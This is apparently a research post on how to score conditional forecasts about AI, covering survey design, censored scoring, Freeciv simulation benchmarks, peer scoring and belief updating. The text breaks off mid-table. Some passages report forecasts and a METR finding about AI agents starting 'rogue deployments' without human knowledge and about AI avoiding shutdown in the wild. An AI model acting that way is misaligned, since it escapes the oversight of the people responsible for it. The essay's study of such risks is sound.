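LEAP had used similar scenarios in 2025. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. Participants could not choose "none of these", and Bouchard thought the lowest option should have been one where progress more or less stalls. Calling such an advanced scenario "slow" might also have led people to expect faster progress than they otherwise would.

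Connacher Murphy, who worked on both surveys, replied that participants had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Murphy added that some participants had complained of the opposite problem, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. A grant-maker who had funded the institute also defended the question, but conceded that it could have included an option for progress that fell short of all three scenarios.

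The "best match" rule ensures that a branch always applies. But the economic study asked people to forecast growth "assuming the slow AI progress scenario", and most would imagine the world that scenario describes. If AI had stalled in 2025, a panel would still have picked the slow scenario, and the scorer would have tested forecasts that assumed capable household robots against a world without them. An extra scenario with even less progress would have fixed that, but it would have added work for participants, whose survey already took eight hours on average.

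Bouchard's objection no longer holds up well for software. A quiz in the economic study gave 2 hours 17 minutes as the longest software task that AI could complete at least half the time in August 2025. By November 2026, METR's estimate was about a working week. Robots were the better example, because Metaculus forecasters did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032, as Bouchard noted in December 2025. When progress is this uneven, any single label fits only roughly, and two panellists could agree on every fact about AI and still vote for different scenarios.

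The worry about framing is harder to dismiss. Nobody can tell how much the descriptions influenced people without giving another group a different set. The economic study may also have influenced answers by quoting an earlier panel's averages in its instructions: 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists' average for moderate was almost the same, at 47.4%, but their averages for slow and rapid were well away from the earlier panel's.

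As Bouchard pointed out, those earlier answers were expected shares of the vote, not probabilities. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario, but the institute had reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. If you are certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid and 45% will choose moderate, you think rapid has no chance of winning.

Murphy at first defended presenting the shares as probabilities. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its wording and was reporting that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The economic study asked directly for the probability that each scenario would win, which gives a scorer something definite to check.

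### Scoring a condition that is still pending

The panel's verdict is years away, as are the deadlines for many AI conditions. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows why it is unfair to get an early result by scoring the events that have already happened and leaving the rest for later. The three researchers, from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, simulated 10,000 products that last six months on average and several forecasters who predict when each one will fail.

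Two of the forecasters know the same facts about every product. One uses them correctly, and the other, a pessimist, expects failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If the scorer counts only those, the pessimist has the better average score, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). Once every product has failed, the accurate forecaster has the better average, 0.495 against 0.576.

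The early count is biased towards the pessimist because it includes only products that failed early. Scoring only the AI milestones that have already arrived would similarly be biased towards people who expect everything to arrive soon.

The fair method uses the pending cases as well. At a fixed time limit, the scorer knows either when the event happened or that it had not happened yet. Statisticians call the second kind of result right-censored. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a 4% chance that a system will pass E by the end of March 2027, 8% by the end of June, 14% by the end of September and 20% by the end of December. If there has been no pass by the end of September, the scorer can already average three Brier scores:

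(0.04² + 0.08² + 0.14²) ÷ 3 = 0.009

A rival who gave 20%, 40% and 60% for the same dates would score 0.187. The December forecast stays open. Taggart and colleagues do this for every moment up to the limit, not just three dates, so their method is in effect a ladder with times as its steps. It also works for forecasters who think the event may never happen.

Some simpler forecasts can also be scored fairly, such as a median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. To score a median at the end of 2029, the scorer treats any later date, whether forecast or actual, as the end of 2029. The penalty is half the gap between the forecast and actual dates. If there has been no pass by then, a median of mid-2028 gets a penalty of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 years, and a median of 2035 gets none. The method extends to other percentiles, and to ranges such as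 "a 50% chance that the pass comes between these two dates".

It does not work for the mean, the average date a forecaster expects. Imagine two forecasters who both see a 90% chance that a system will pass E in exactly one year and a 10% chance that it will take more than four. In that slower case, one expects the pass after five years and the other after 25. Their means are

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.4 years

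0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 25 = 3.4 years

A scorer who checks after four years will see the same evidence whichever forecaster is right about the slow case. Both forecasters therefore expect the same score for any given answer, so no scoring formula can make 1.4 the best answer for one and 3.4 the best answer for the other. Asking for medians avoids this problem, because both medians are one year. Someone who wants an early check on AI timelines should ask for medians or probabilities by date, not the "expected" year.

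Forecasters whose predicted dates all fall after the time limit will get the same early score, however much they disagree about what comes later. Rankings can also change with the limit. In the simulation, one forecaster was well informed but expected failures too late, and another was less informed but accurate. The first scored better at six months (0.380 against 0.440, where lower is better) and slightly worse at twelve months (0.943 against 0.920).

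The method can work even when the event usually doesn't happen in time. Taggart and colleagues used it to compare two systems that forecast when an Australian river would flood. On more than 81% of the occasions when the systems issued forecasts, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven-day limit, but the data still showed that one system was better. X fails about as often in the running example.

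However, these scores test forecasts of when X will happen, and q remains untested until X happens. After that, the scorer can treat Y in the same way, counting from the date of X. If the limit for Y is 12 months, the scorer should include only conditions that occurred at least 12 months ago. Adding a more recent condition just because its outcome has already happened would bring back the bias towards early events.

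A withdrawn test is harder to handle because the method relies on a time limit that everyone knows in advance. If a developer stops running E at an unpredictable moment, the missing results may differ from the others in ways nobody can measure. This risk is greatest if the developer stopped because its next system was likely to pass.

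## Can a conditional forecast earn credit when its condition never occurred?

If no system passes evaluation E by the end of 2027, there will be no outcome to score q against, however carefully the question was worded. To score q anyway, a scorer needs a substitute for the missing outcome. Researchers have tried simulated worlds, other people's forecasts and the forecaster's remaining probabilities. A scorer can also look for similar cases in which the condition did occur.

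### Playing out the missing branch

Unlike history, a computer simulation can be replayed from a saved point. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, therefore used simulations in its programme *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, which looked for better ways to judge what would have happened in different circumstances. According to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, hundreds of people tested the methods by predicting outcomes in complex simulations.

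*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) presents a similar test for language models. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Each model reads a report on one game at turn 60, with tables, maps and a history of events. It then answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers have already run the game to those later turns, so they can score the answers immediately.

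The questions are hard. Lee and colleagues examined nine models closely, and their average Brier scores on yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The models made few mistakes when asked about turn 60 itself, so misreading the reports was not the main problem.

The test separates two things that "the chance of Y if X" can mean:

- P(Y|X) is the chance of Y in games where X comes about by itself.
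- P(Y|do(X)) is the chance of Y when someone reaches into the game and makes X happen.

The two can differ, as they did for Dynomight's coin B, because the cases where X happens may be unusual in other ways. If strong civilisations are the most likely to become republics, republics will grow rich more often even if the change of government has no effect on wealth.

To score forecasts of P(Y|do(X)), Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, make one change and play on. The altered game comes close to Stalnaker's nearest world, but its outcome can be observed. In their pilots, they either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They then scored each model's forecasts, made with and without the condition, against what happened in the altered game. All nine models did better on average when they took the change into account, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the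 republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Some of the improvement for the gold may have required little insight, since the benchmark includes questions about the size of the treasury.

A model might also change its answers merely because a question contains an "if". Lee and colleagues checked this with Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine. Its Brier score was 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, close to the 0.169 it scored without one. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues infer that the wording alone does not explain the response. That seems right, but the model would have scored better by answering 50% throughout.

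Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations that are too small to fully test forecasting under interventions. The game is also much simpler than the real world, and its computer players follow fixed rules instead of adapting as people would.

### Right direction, wrong size

A larger study with newer models had less favourable results. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 475 Freeciv games and eleven kinds of edit, from extra gold to a change in one civilisation's attitude towards another. For each eligible saved game, they continued play from an edited copy, an unedited copy, and a copy with a placebo edit that should hardly matter.

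Their main measure is 1 minus the ratio of the total error in the predicted effects to the total size of the real effects. Exact predictions score 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If an edit really adds 10 to some quantity and the model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, even though the model got the direction right.

All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting, from −0.65 up to −0.08 for Claude Opus 5. Most did better than chance on the direction of the effect. But they shifted their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones, and between 17% and 35% of their predictions in the right direction were more than twice as large as they should have been. A scorer who gave full credit for direction would have rewarded models that predicted the size of the effect less accurately than someone who ignored the edits.

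Skill at ordinary forecasting did not carry over reliably either. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at forecasting quantities in unedited games, but only middling at predicting which way an edit would move them. A good record on plain questions therefore does not guarantee a good q.

Even inside a game, the "true" answer depends on the people who wrote the software. In standard Freeciv, several of the computer players' personality traits had little or no effect, so Li and colleagues changed the code to make them matter. That change could turn a wrong forecast about what a more aggressive leader would do into a correct one.

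In the running example, the forecaster's q is P(Y|X), since passing E only has to be a warning sign of an incident, but the pilots scored P(Y|do(X)). Lee and colleagues propose measuring P(Y|X) by counting how often events occur together across many games, but they have not released that part. They also suggest replaying one position many times with different random numbers. If an event followed in 300 of 1,000 runs, the scorer could compare the forecast with 30% instead of a single yes or no. That would remove most of the luck from the score, which is not possible with a real outcome.

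The bigger problem is that nobody has a trustworthy simulator of AI development comparable to Freeciv. Anyone who built one would have to decide how often a serious incident follows a pass on E, which is the number in dispute, so the forecaster's score would measure agreement with the designer. Learning the simulator from data helps only partly. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learned simulator that can answer "what if" questions about market movements, with the caveat that its comparisons are conditional and not truly counterfactual.

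Forecasts are particularly weak on sudden shocks, such as a serious AI incident. Lee and colleagues cite a companion analysis, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), in which forecasts gave each treasury only a 10% chance of falling below a certain level. By turns 240 to 270, about half had fallen below it.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

A conditional forecast can be scored against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams that do not communicate. Each person's score depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The organiser could score q this way as soon as both teams had answered, whether or not a system ever passed E.

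Paying people to agree does not obviously make them honest. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number, the only equilibrium is for all three to say 500 million.

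Karger and colleagues tested whether this works with 1,284 people recruited online and 17 superforecasters. In early June 2021, both groups forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, Covid-19 cases and the temperature in New York. Each online participant was randomly assigned a prize for matching the outcome, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn by lot. The table gives each group's median standardised error, with lower numbers meaning greater accuracy.

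| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error of full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize drawn by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, people who aimed to match the panel did as well as people who aimed at the truth, as far as a study of this size can show. On the full range of forecasts, they did slightly worse. Both groups did better than people who had no incentive to be accurate. This is good evidence that a peer score can motivate people to forecast carefully. But all ten questions resolved within four weeks and had plenty of recent data, and none was conditional.

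The second study was closer to the problem of an untested q. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, first with no sudden change of policy and then under each of 13 policies or packages, such as a federal mask mandate. They had to imagine the government imposing each policy immediately with everything else unchanged, so they were estimating P(Y|do(X)). The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

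Most of those forecasts can never be checked against an outcome, but the one that assumed no sudden change can. Its combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but there were nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The teams could still have been right about which policies would save the most lives, and the 2020 death count was within the range they thought possible. But nobody could have detected the error from their agreement. Anyone who privately expected 379,000 would have earned less by saying so, because the other team's median was near 280,000.

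The same thing could happen with E. Suppose both teams rely on the same mistaken argument and estimate q at 50%. One member notices the mistake and now believes q is 20%. Reporting 20% would earn that person a penalty of (0.20 − 0.50)² = 0.09, while repeating the mistaken 50% would earn no penalty.

Karger and colleagues' remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that people search independently, and 50 people who have all read the same flawed report offer much less protection. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants also admitted that they sometimes hadn't reported their exact beliefs, although they put the average difference at only 15%.

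### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to make the comparison with other people more demanding. Forecasters report one at a time, and each sees every earlier report. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast replaces the outcome. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money according to how much they improved on the previous report.

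If the previous report was g, yours is f and the final one is v, you earn

v × ln(f ÷ g) + (1 − v) × ln((1 − f) ÷ (1 − g))

If you raise the forecast from 30% to 50%, you earn 0.17 when the market closes at 60% and lose 0.17 when it closes at 20%. People who repeat the previous number earn nothing, so if everyone does that, nobody earns anything.

The argument for honest reporting assumes that the last forecaster knows more than you do. If you believe 50%, and someone honest who has all your information and more will later answer the same question, your best guess of their answer is also 50%. If you expected them to say 60%, you would already have a reason to believe 60%. You might still hope to mislead them with your own report. The flat fee addresses this because everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast is followed by several people, whose new information outweighs any attempt to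 mislead.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, so each person does best by reporting honestly if they expect everyone else to. The proof assumes that people start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. The last assumption rules out the shared mistake that spoils reciprocal scoring. If everyone's evidence comes from the same flawed report, the final forecaster will repeat the report's error, and the market will reward people for making it.

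Conditional forecasts raise another difficulty, because the proof concerns plain questions such as whether there will be an incident. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and later forecasters will find out which. If it is fast, there is a 30% chance of a pass on E and a 60% chance that an incident follows a pass. If it is slow, the chances are 10% and 20%. These numbers agree with the running example:

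p = 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.20

q = (0.50 × 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.20) ÷ 0.20 = 0.50

But the final forecaster is equally likely to say 60% or 20%, which averages 40%, so someone who believes that q is 50% does best by reporting 40%. The two figures differ because passes are more common when progress is fast. The fast case therefore has more weight in q, while a market that settles whether or not there is a pass weights both cases equally. Settling only after a pass would correct this, but q would still go untested four times in five.

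There is little evidence from practice. Srinivasan and colleagues describe tests of mechanisms like theirs as limited, with mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled it at its final prices because the replications took too long. That accuracy may not carry over to markets openly settled this way, because the traders thought they were betting on real results and might have traded differently if they had known that only the price mattered.

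### Checking the forecaster's arithmetic

A scorer can find some errors without an outcome or a second forecaster. The probabilities in the running example must satisfy P(Y) = pq + (1 − p)r. If the forecaster keeps p at 0.20, q at 0.50 and r at 0.10 but puts the overall chance of an incident at 30% instead of 18%, at least one of the four numbers must be wrong.

A trader who could deal at the forecaster's prices would profit whatever happened. The trader sells the forecaster a share in Y for $0.30, then buys a refundable share in "if X, then Y" for $0.50, a refundable share in "if not X, then Y" for $0.10, and four tenths of a share in X for $0.08. After subtracting the $0.30 received, the trades cost $0.38.

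| Result | "If X, then Y" | "If not X, then Y" | 0.4 shares in X | Owed on Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | $1.00 | $0.10 refund | $0.40 | −$1.00 | $0.50 |
| X without Y | $0 | $0.10 refund | $0.40 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Y without X | $0.50 refund | $1.00 | $0 | −$1.00 | $0.50 |
| Neither | $0.50 refund | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.50 |

The trader makes $0.12 every time, the gap between 30% and 18%. The scorer can see the mistake on the day of the forecast, but not which number is wrong.

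Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, apply this idea to language models. They ask a model logically related questions separately and measure the guaranteed profit a trader could make from the answers. Their ten checks include the formula for P(Y) and the rule that the chance of X and Y together must equal pq. They count a violation as serious if it is at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, seriously violated the formula for P(Y) in nearly half of the tests. It seriously violated the rule for pq in 41% of the tests on one set of questions and 66% on another.

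Models that broke the rule for pq tended to be less accurate on questions with known answers. The correlation between violations and Brier scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.92, depending on the questions and how violations were measured. For the P(Y) formula, the correlation was 0.77 in one comparison and between −0.11 and 0.20 in the other three. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited set of models, and they note that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. The results therefore weakly support using consistency to compare forecasters, but they don't justify treating a consistent forecast as correct.

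When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate. A model can also pass several checks, including the formula for P(Y), by answering 50% to everything, since 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50.

Coherence is especially weak where a conditional forecaster most needs help. Take a rival who agrees that p is 0.20 and P(Y) is 0.18, but puts q at 90% and r at zero. The rival's numbers fit together perfectly:

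0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.18

With that p and P(Y), any q from zero to 90% is coherent if the forecaster picks a suitable r. If p were 0.10, every q would be coherent. The less likely X is, the less the rules of probability restrict q. An incoherent set of forecasts must contain an error, so a scorer can fairly deduct credit for it. Passing the check only shows that the forecaster has avoided one kind of mistake.

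### Borrowing results from similar cases

A scorer could also count how often a serious incident followed when systems passed other evaluations similar to E. This method uses real events, but someone has to decide which evaluations are similar enough, and that decision can determine which forecaster scores better.

Suppose systems have passed ten other evaluations, and incidents followed three of them. Measured against that 30% rate, the forecaster's 50% has a squared error of 0.04, and a rival's 80% has an error of 0.25. Suppose also that only four of the ten evaluations tested dangerous abilities, as E does, and that those four include the three followed by incidents. Measured against the 75% rate for those four, the forecaster's error rises to 0.06 and the rival's falls to 0.0025. Either set of evaluations is defensible, and if the scorer chooses between them after seeing the results,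 the score mostly reflects that choice.

The small sample adds to the uncertainty. If the true rate were 50%, ten independent cases would still produce three or fewer incidents about 17% of the time. A longer list would reduce the noise, but the added cases would usually be less like E.

The cases in which a condition occurred may also differ from the one in which it didn't. Systems pass easy evaluations before hard ones, so easy evaluations will be overrepresented in a list of passes. If harder evaluations detect more dangerous systems, the list will understate the risk after a pass on E.

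Karger and colleagues ran into the problem of choosing cases when they compared their Covid forecasts with later research. The forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people as the second least effective of 13 options, and a study of 114 areas in Europe found that restrictions on large gatherings did little. Karger and colleagues counted this as agreement. The forecasters had also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggested that the orders in those studies were less strict than the one in their question. That may be true, but the European restrictions also differed from the ban in their question, and the comparison is a weak test if such differences are used only to excuse disagreement.

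The best protection against choosing evidence to suit the forecaster is to list the cases, or an exact rule for choosing them, before anyone knows their outcomes. The scorer should then use every case that qualifies and publish how many there were. This still wouldn't show what would have happened after a pass on E.

### How to label substitute credit

None of these methods justifies full credit. Each compares q with something other than what happened after X, and a forecaster can do well on any of them while being badly wrong about E. They are still worth recording, provided that the label shows what the scorer compared. For the running example, the entries might look like this:

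| Substitute | Entry beside the untested 50% |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated: incident in 30% of 1,000 runs of a named model |
| Other forecasters | Peer: other team's median was 40% |
| Coherence | Coherent: p and P(Y) allow any q up to 90% |
| Similar cases | Analogues: incidents after 3 of 10 passes, list fixed in advance |

These peer scores should stay out of the forecaster's average Brier score because they are not on the same scale as outcome scores, even though both use the same formula. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25 against a real outcome, but only 0.01 against a peer median of 40%. If someone makes five such forecasts and X occurs for only one, averaging one score of 0.25 with four of 0.01 gives 0.058, which is almost as generous as the 0.05 expected under free credit.

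Peer scores may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for judging whether a particular forecast was right. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck, and suggests that scores based on other people's forecasts could identify capable people sooner. Someone choosing whom to consult can accept weaker evidence than someone deciding whether q was right.

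Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call measures of this kind "silver-standard", as opposed to the gold standard of real outcomes. They warn that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. They would give peer scores weight only where these have proved useful, for instance by predicting real outcomes. They propose asking for a peer forecast alongside every question that will eventually have an answer.

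The same could work for conditionals. A platform could give every conditional forecast a peer score at the start, then compare those scores with the outcomes where X occurred. With 100 forecasts and a p of 0.20, it would have about 20 cases to check. These would not be a random sample, because likely conditions occur more often than unlikely ones. Peer scores could match outcomes well for familiar, probable conditions and still be a poor guide for improbable ones, where the scorer has nothing else to use.

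## What should a forecaster conclude when the indicator does not fire?

If 2027 ends and no system has passed evaluation E, the forecaster should think again about Y, even though q stays untested. The original 18% chance of an incident consisted of 10 points for a pass followed by an incident and 8 points for an incident without a pass. The 10 points have gone. The other 8 now have to be compared with the 80% chance that no system would pass:

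0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.10

If no system passes, and without other relevant news, the forecaster should lower the probability of an incident from 18% to r, the 10% forecast for that case. Staying at 18% would ignore the evidence, but zero would be too low because an incident can happen without a pass. Going below 10% because no system passed would count the same evidence twice, since r already assumes that.

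### How much silence is worth

The size of the change depends on how likely X was and how much it mattered:

- If X fails, the chance of Y falls by p(q − r) = 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08.
- If X occurs, the chance of Y rises by (1 − p)(q − r) = 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32.

A pass would have moved the forecast four times as far as the lack of one did, but no pass was four times as likely, so the expected rise and the expected fall cancel out. People often break this rule in conversation by saying that a pass would alarm them but the lack of one wouldn't reassure them at all, which is a contradiction unless they thought a pass was impossible.

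In the running example, the indicator's failure to fire is weak evidence because the forecaster already thought a pass was unlikely. If p were 0.90 and q and r stayed the same, the chance of an incident would start at 46%, and a failure to pass would cut it by 36 points. If X is instead a hopeful sign, such as a breakthrough in AI safety, q is lower than r, and the forecaster should become more worried when X does not occur.

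The forecaster can start before January 2028. Suppose that they had spread the 20% chance of a pass over 2027 as in the earlier example (4% by the end of March, 8% by June and 14% by September), and that an incident is equally likely after an early or a late pass.

| No pass by the end of | Remaining chance of a pass in 2027 | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 20% | 18% |
| March 2027 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
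| June 2027 | 13.0% | 15.2% |
| September 2027 | 7.0% | 12.8% |
| December 2027 | 0% | 10% |

### Grading the change of mind

A forecaster who states p, q and r in advance has in effect promised to move from 18% to 10% if X does not occur. A scorer can check this in January 2028, two years before the deadline for Y. If the forecaster then says 16%, they have moved 2 of the promised 8 points. This check compares a forecaster's planned update with their actual one, whereas the consistency checks described earlier compare answers to related questions asked together.

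Keeping the promise doesn't make a forecast accurate. A sceptic who puts both q and r at 18% has promised not to change their forecast, so they can get full marks by doing nothing. The grade is mainly useful for identifying people who claim that an indicator is important and then ignore it.

Accounting for other news is harder. A narrowly avoided disaster in November 2027 might justify staying at 18% even though X did not occur. Asking for forecasts the day before the deadline and the day after would exclude most other news, but it would also miss most of the change, since the forecaster should already have been revising for months. A better method is to ask forecasters which other events affected their answer, and by how much, before reminding them of their original r. Someone who lists only reasons to leave their forecast unchanged probably isn't weighing the evidence fairly.

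### An indicator due in 2030

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 participants spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

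Eleven participants were "concerned", most of them AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. The other eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap.

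Participants also looked for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models had three abilities: devising effective strategies for replicating autonomously, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down "in the wild". The medians were:

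| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 25% | 1% |
| Initial chance of catastrophe | 25% | 0.10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 25% | 1.0% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 22.78% | 0.10% |

If the indicator fired, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried. If it didn't, the sceptics' views would hardly change, since they expect that result anyway, but the concerned group would become a little less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that AI would have progressed for years beyond the models of 2023 without these plausible dangers becoming apparent. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the case where the indicator doesn't fire.

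Two participants, known by the aliases Yael and Blake, show the effect more clearly than the medians do. Yael, who was concerned, gave catastrophe a 22.9% chance, which would rise to 30.5% after a positive answer and fall to 19.4% after a negative one. Blake, a sceptic, would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap between them, 22.7 points, would therefore grow to about 30 points if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and shrink to 19 if they didn't. Weighting the two results by a combined estimate of their likelihood, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the question to remove about 5% of the disagreement. (They give an expected gap of 21.48 points, though a plain average of their rounded figures comes to about 21.7.)

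The concerned column in the table looks inconsistent because it shows medians of different people's answers. A single forecaster whose risk estimate stays at 25% after a positive answer should also keep it there after a negative one. But the concerned group disagreed about whether a positive answer would raise or lower the risk. Some thought it would be good news, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. Those forecasters should be more worried if evaluators find nothing.

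### Promises that nobody made aloud

Participants never stated the figures for a negative answer. They gave the chance of a positive answer and the risk of catastrophe if it came, and Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the rest from each person's overall forecast. For Yael, the calculation is

(0.229 − 0.315 × 0.305) ÷ (1 − 0.315) = 0.194

The arithmetic is correct, but Yael may never have thought about the 19.4% it implies. If Yael is still at 23% in 2031, it will be unclear whether they are being stubborn or never believed that figure. Anyone planning to grade changes of mind should ask for r directly and have forecasters resolve any conflict with the implied figure at the start.

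Other answers from the study also suggest caution. One question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median forecast of catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, which was below their forecast with no condition. Yet the implied forecast if the events did not happen was about 23% both times. When X is unlikely, even a large error in q has little effect on r, so forecasters can be fairly clear about what they will think if X does not happen, even if they have little idea what they would think if it did.

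The concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their views. But six of them lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of the six gave the policy response to AI as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination to slow AI development seemed more likely. The group's median fell by five points in eight weeks, more than twice as far as it was supposed to fall if evaluators found nothing by 2030. A scorer in 2031 would struggle to separate a two-point change from the effects of all the other news. The sceptics' promised change is even smaller, from 0.10% to 0.09% if we treat their medians as one person's beliefs.

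Two indicators that don't fire can also move a forecast in opposite directions. Another question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. The concerned group's median forecast was 6% if that happened and 32% if it didn't. Suppose that by 2031 evaluators have found nothing and fewer than three of the researchers have said their estimates halved. The first result should make the concerned group less worried and the second more worried, but adding the two changes together would be wrong because the indicators may be related. The study didn't collect forecasts that assumed answers to more than one question.

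### No finding, or nothing to find?

The evaluator question depends on what evaluators conclude as well as on what AI can do. The same distinction matters for E if a company might pass it and keep the result private. Suppose that the public would hear about only three quarters of passes. Then hearing nothing leaves a 5% chance of a secret pass alongside the 80% chance of no pass, and the forecaster should move to

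(0.05 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) ÷ 0.85 = 0.12

instead of 10%. The less reliable the evaluators, the less reassuring their silence should be.

The wording of the question could also cause arguments. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what counts as avoiding shutdown. It could mean keeping spare copies with several cloud providers, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would be much harder. A negative answer would be much less reassuring if it meant only that AI couldn't do the harder version.

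The question remains open in late 2026, but the abilities seem less remote than they did to the sceptics. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. That conclusion does not establish that they can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild.

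The closest thing to a follow-up is research on the 2022 forecasting tournament from which the institute recruited the sceptics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion there did not materially change either side's views, despite incentives to share good arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Their similar accuracy gives neither side much reason to defer to the other, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind in the way they had said they would.

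### A laboratory trial with a quicker answer

A faster test comes from biology, where the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in 2025 of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models.

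There were good reasons to expect a large effect. METR (2026), in a post by a researcher who worked on the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But only 5.2% of the group with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. The 153 participants were split evenly, so the difference is about one person and means very little. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the language-model group was ahead on 16 of 17 more detailed comparisons.

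Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* before the trial's results were known: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked for forecasts of those results and of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again.

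| Median forecast | Before | Trial result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
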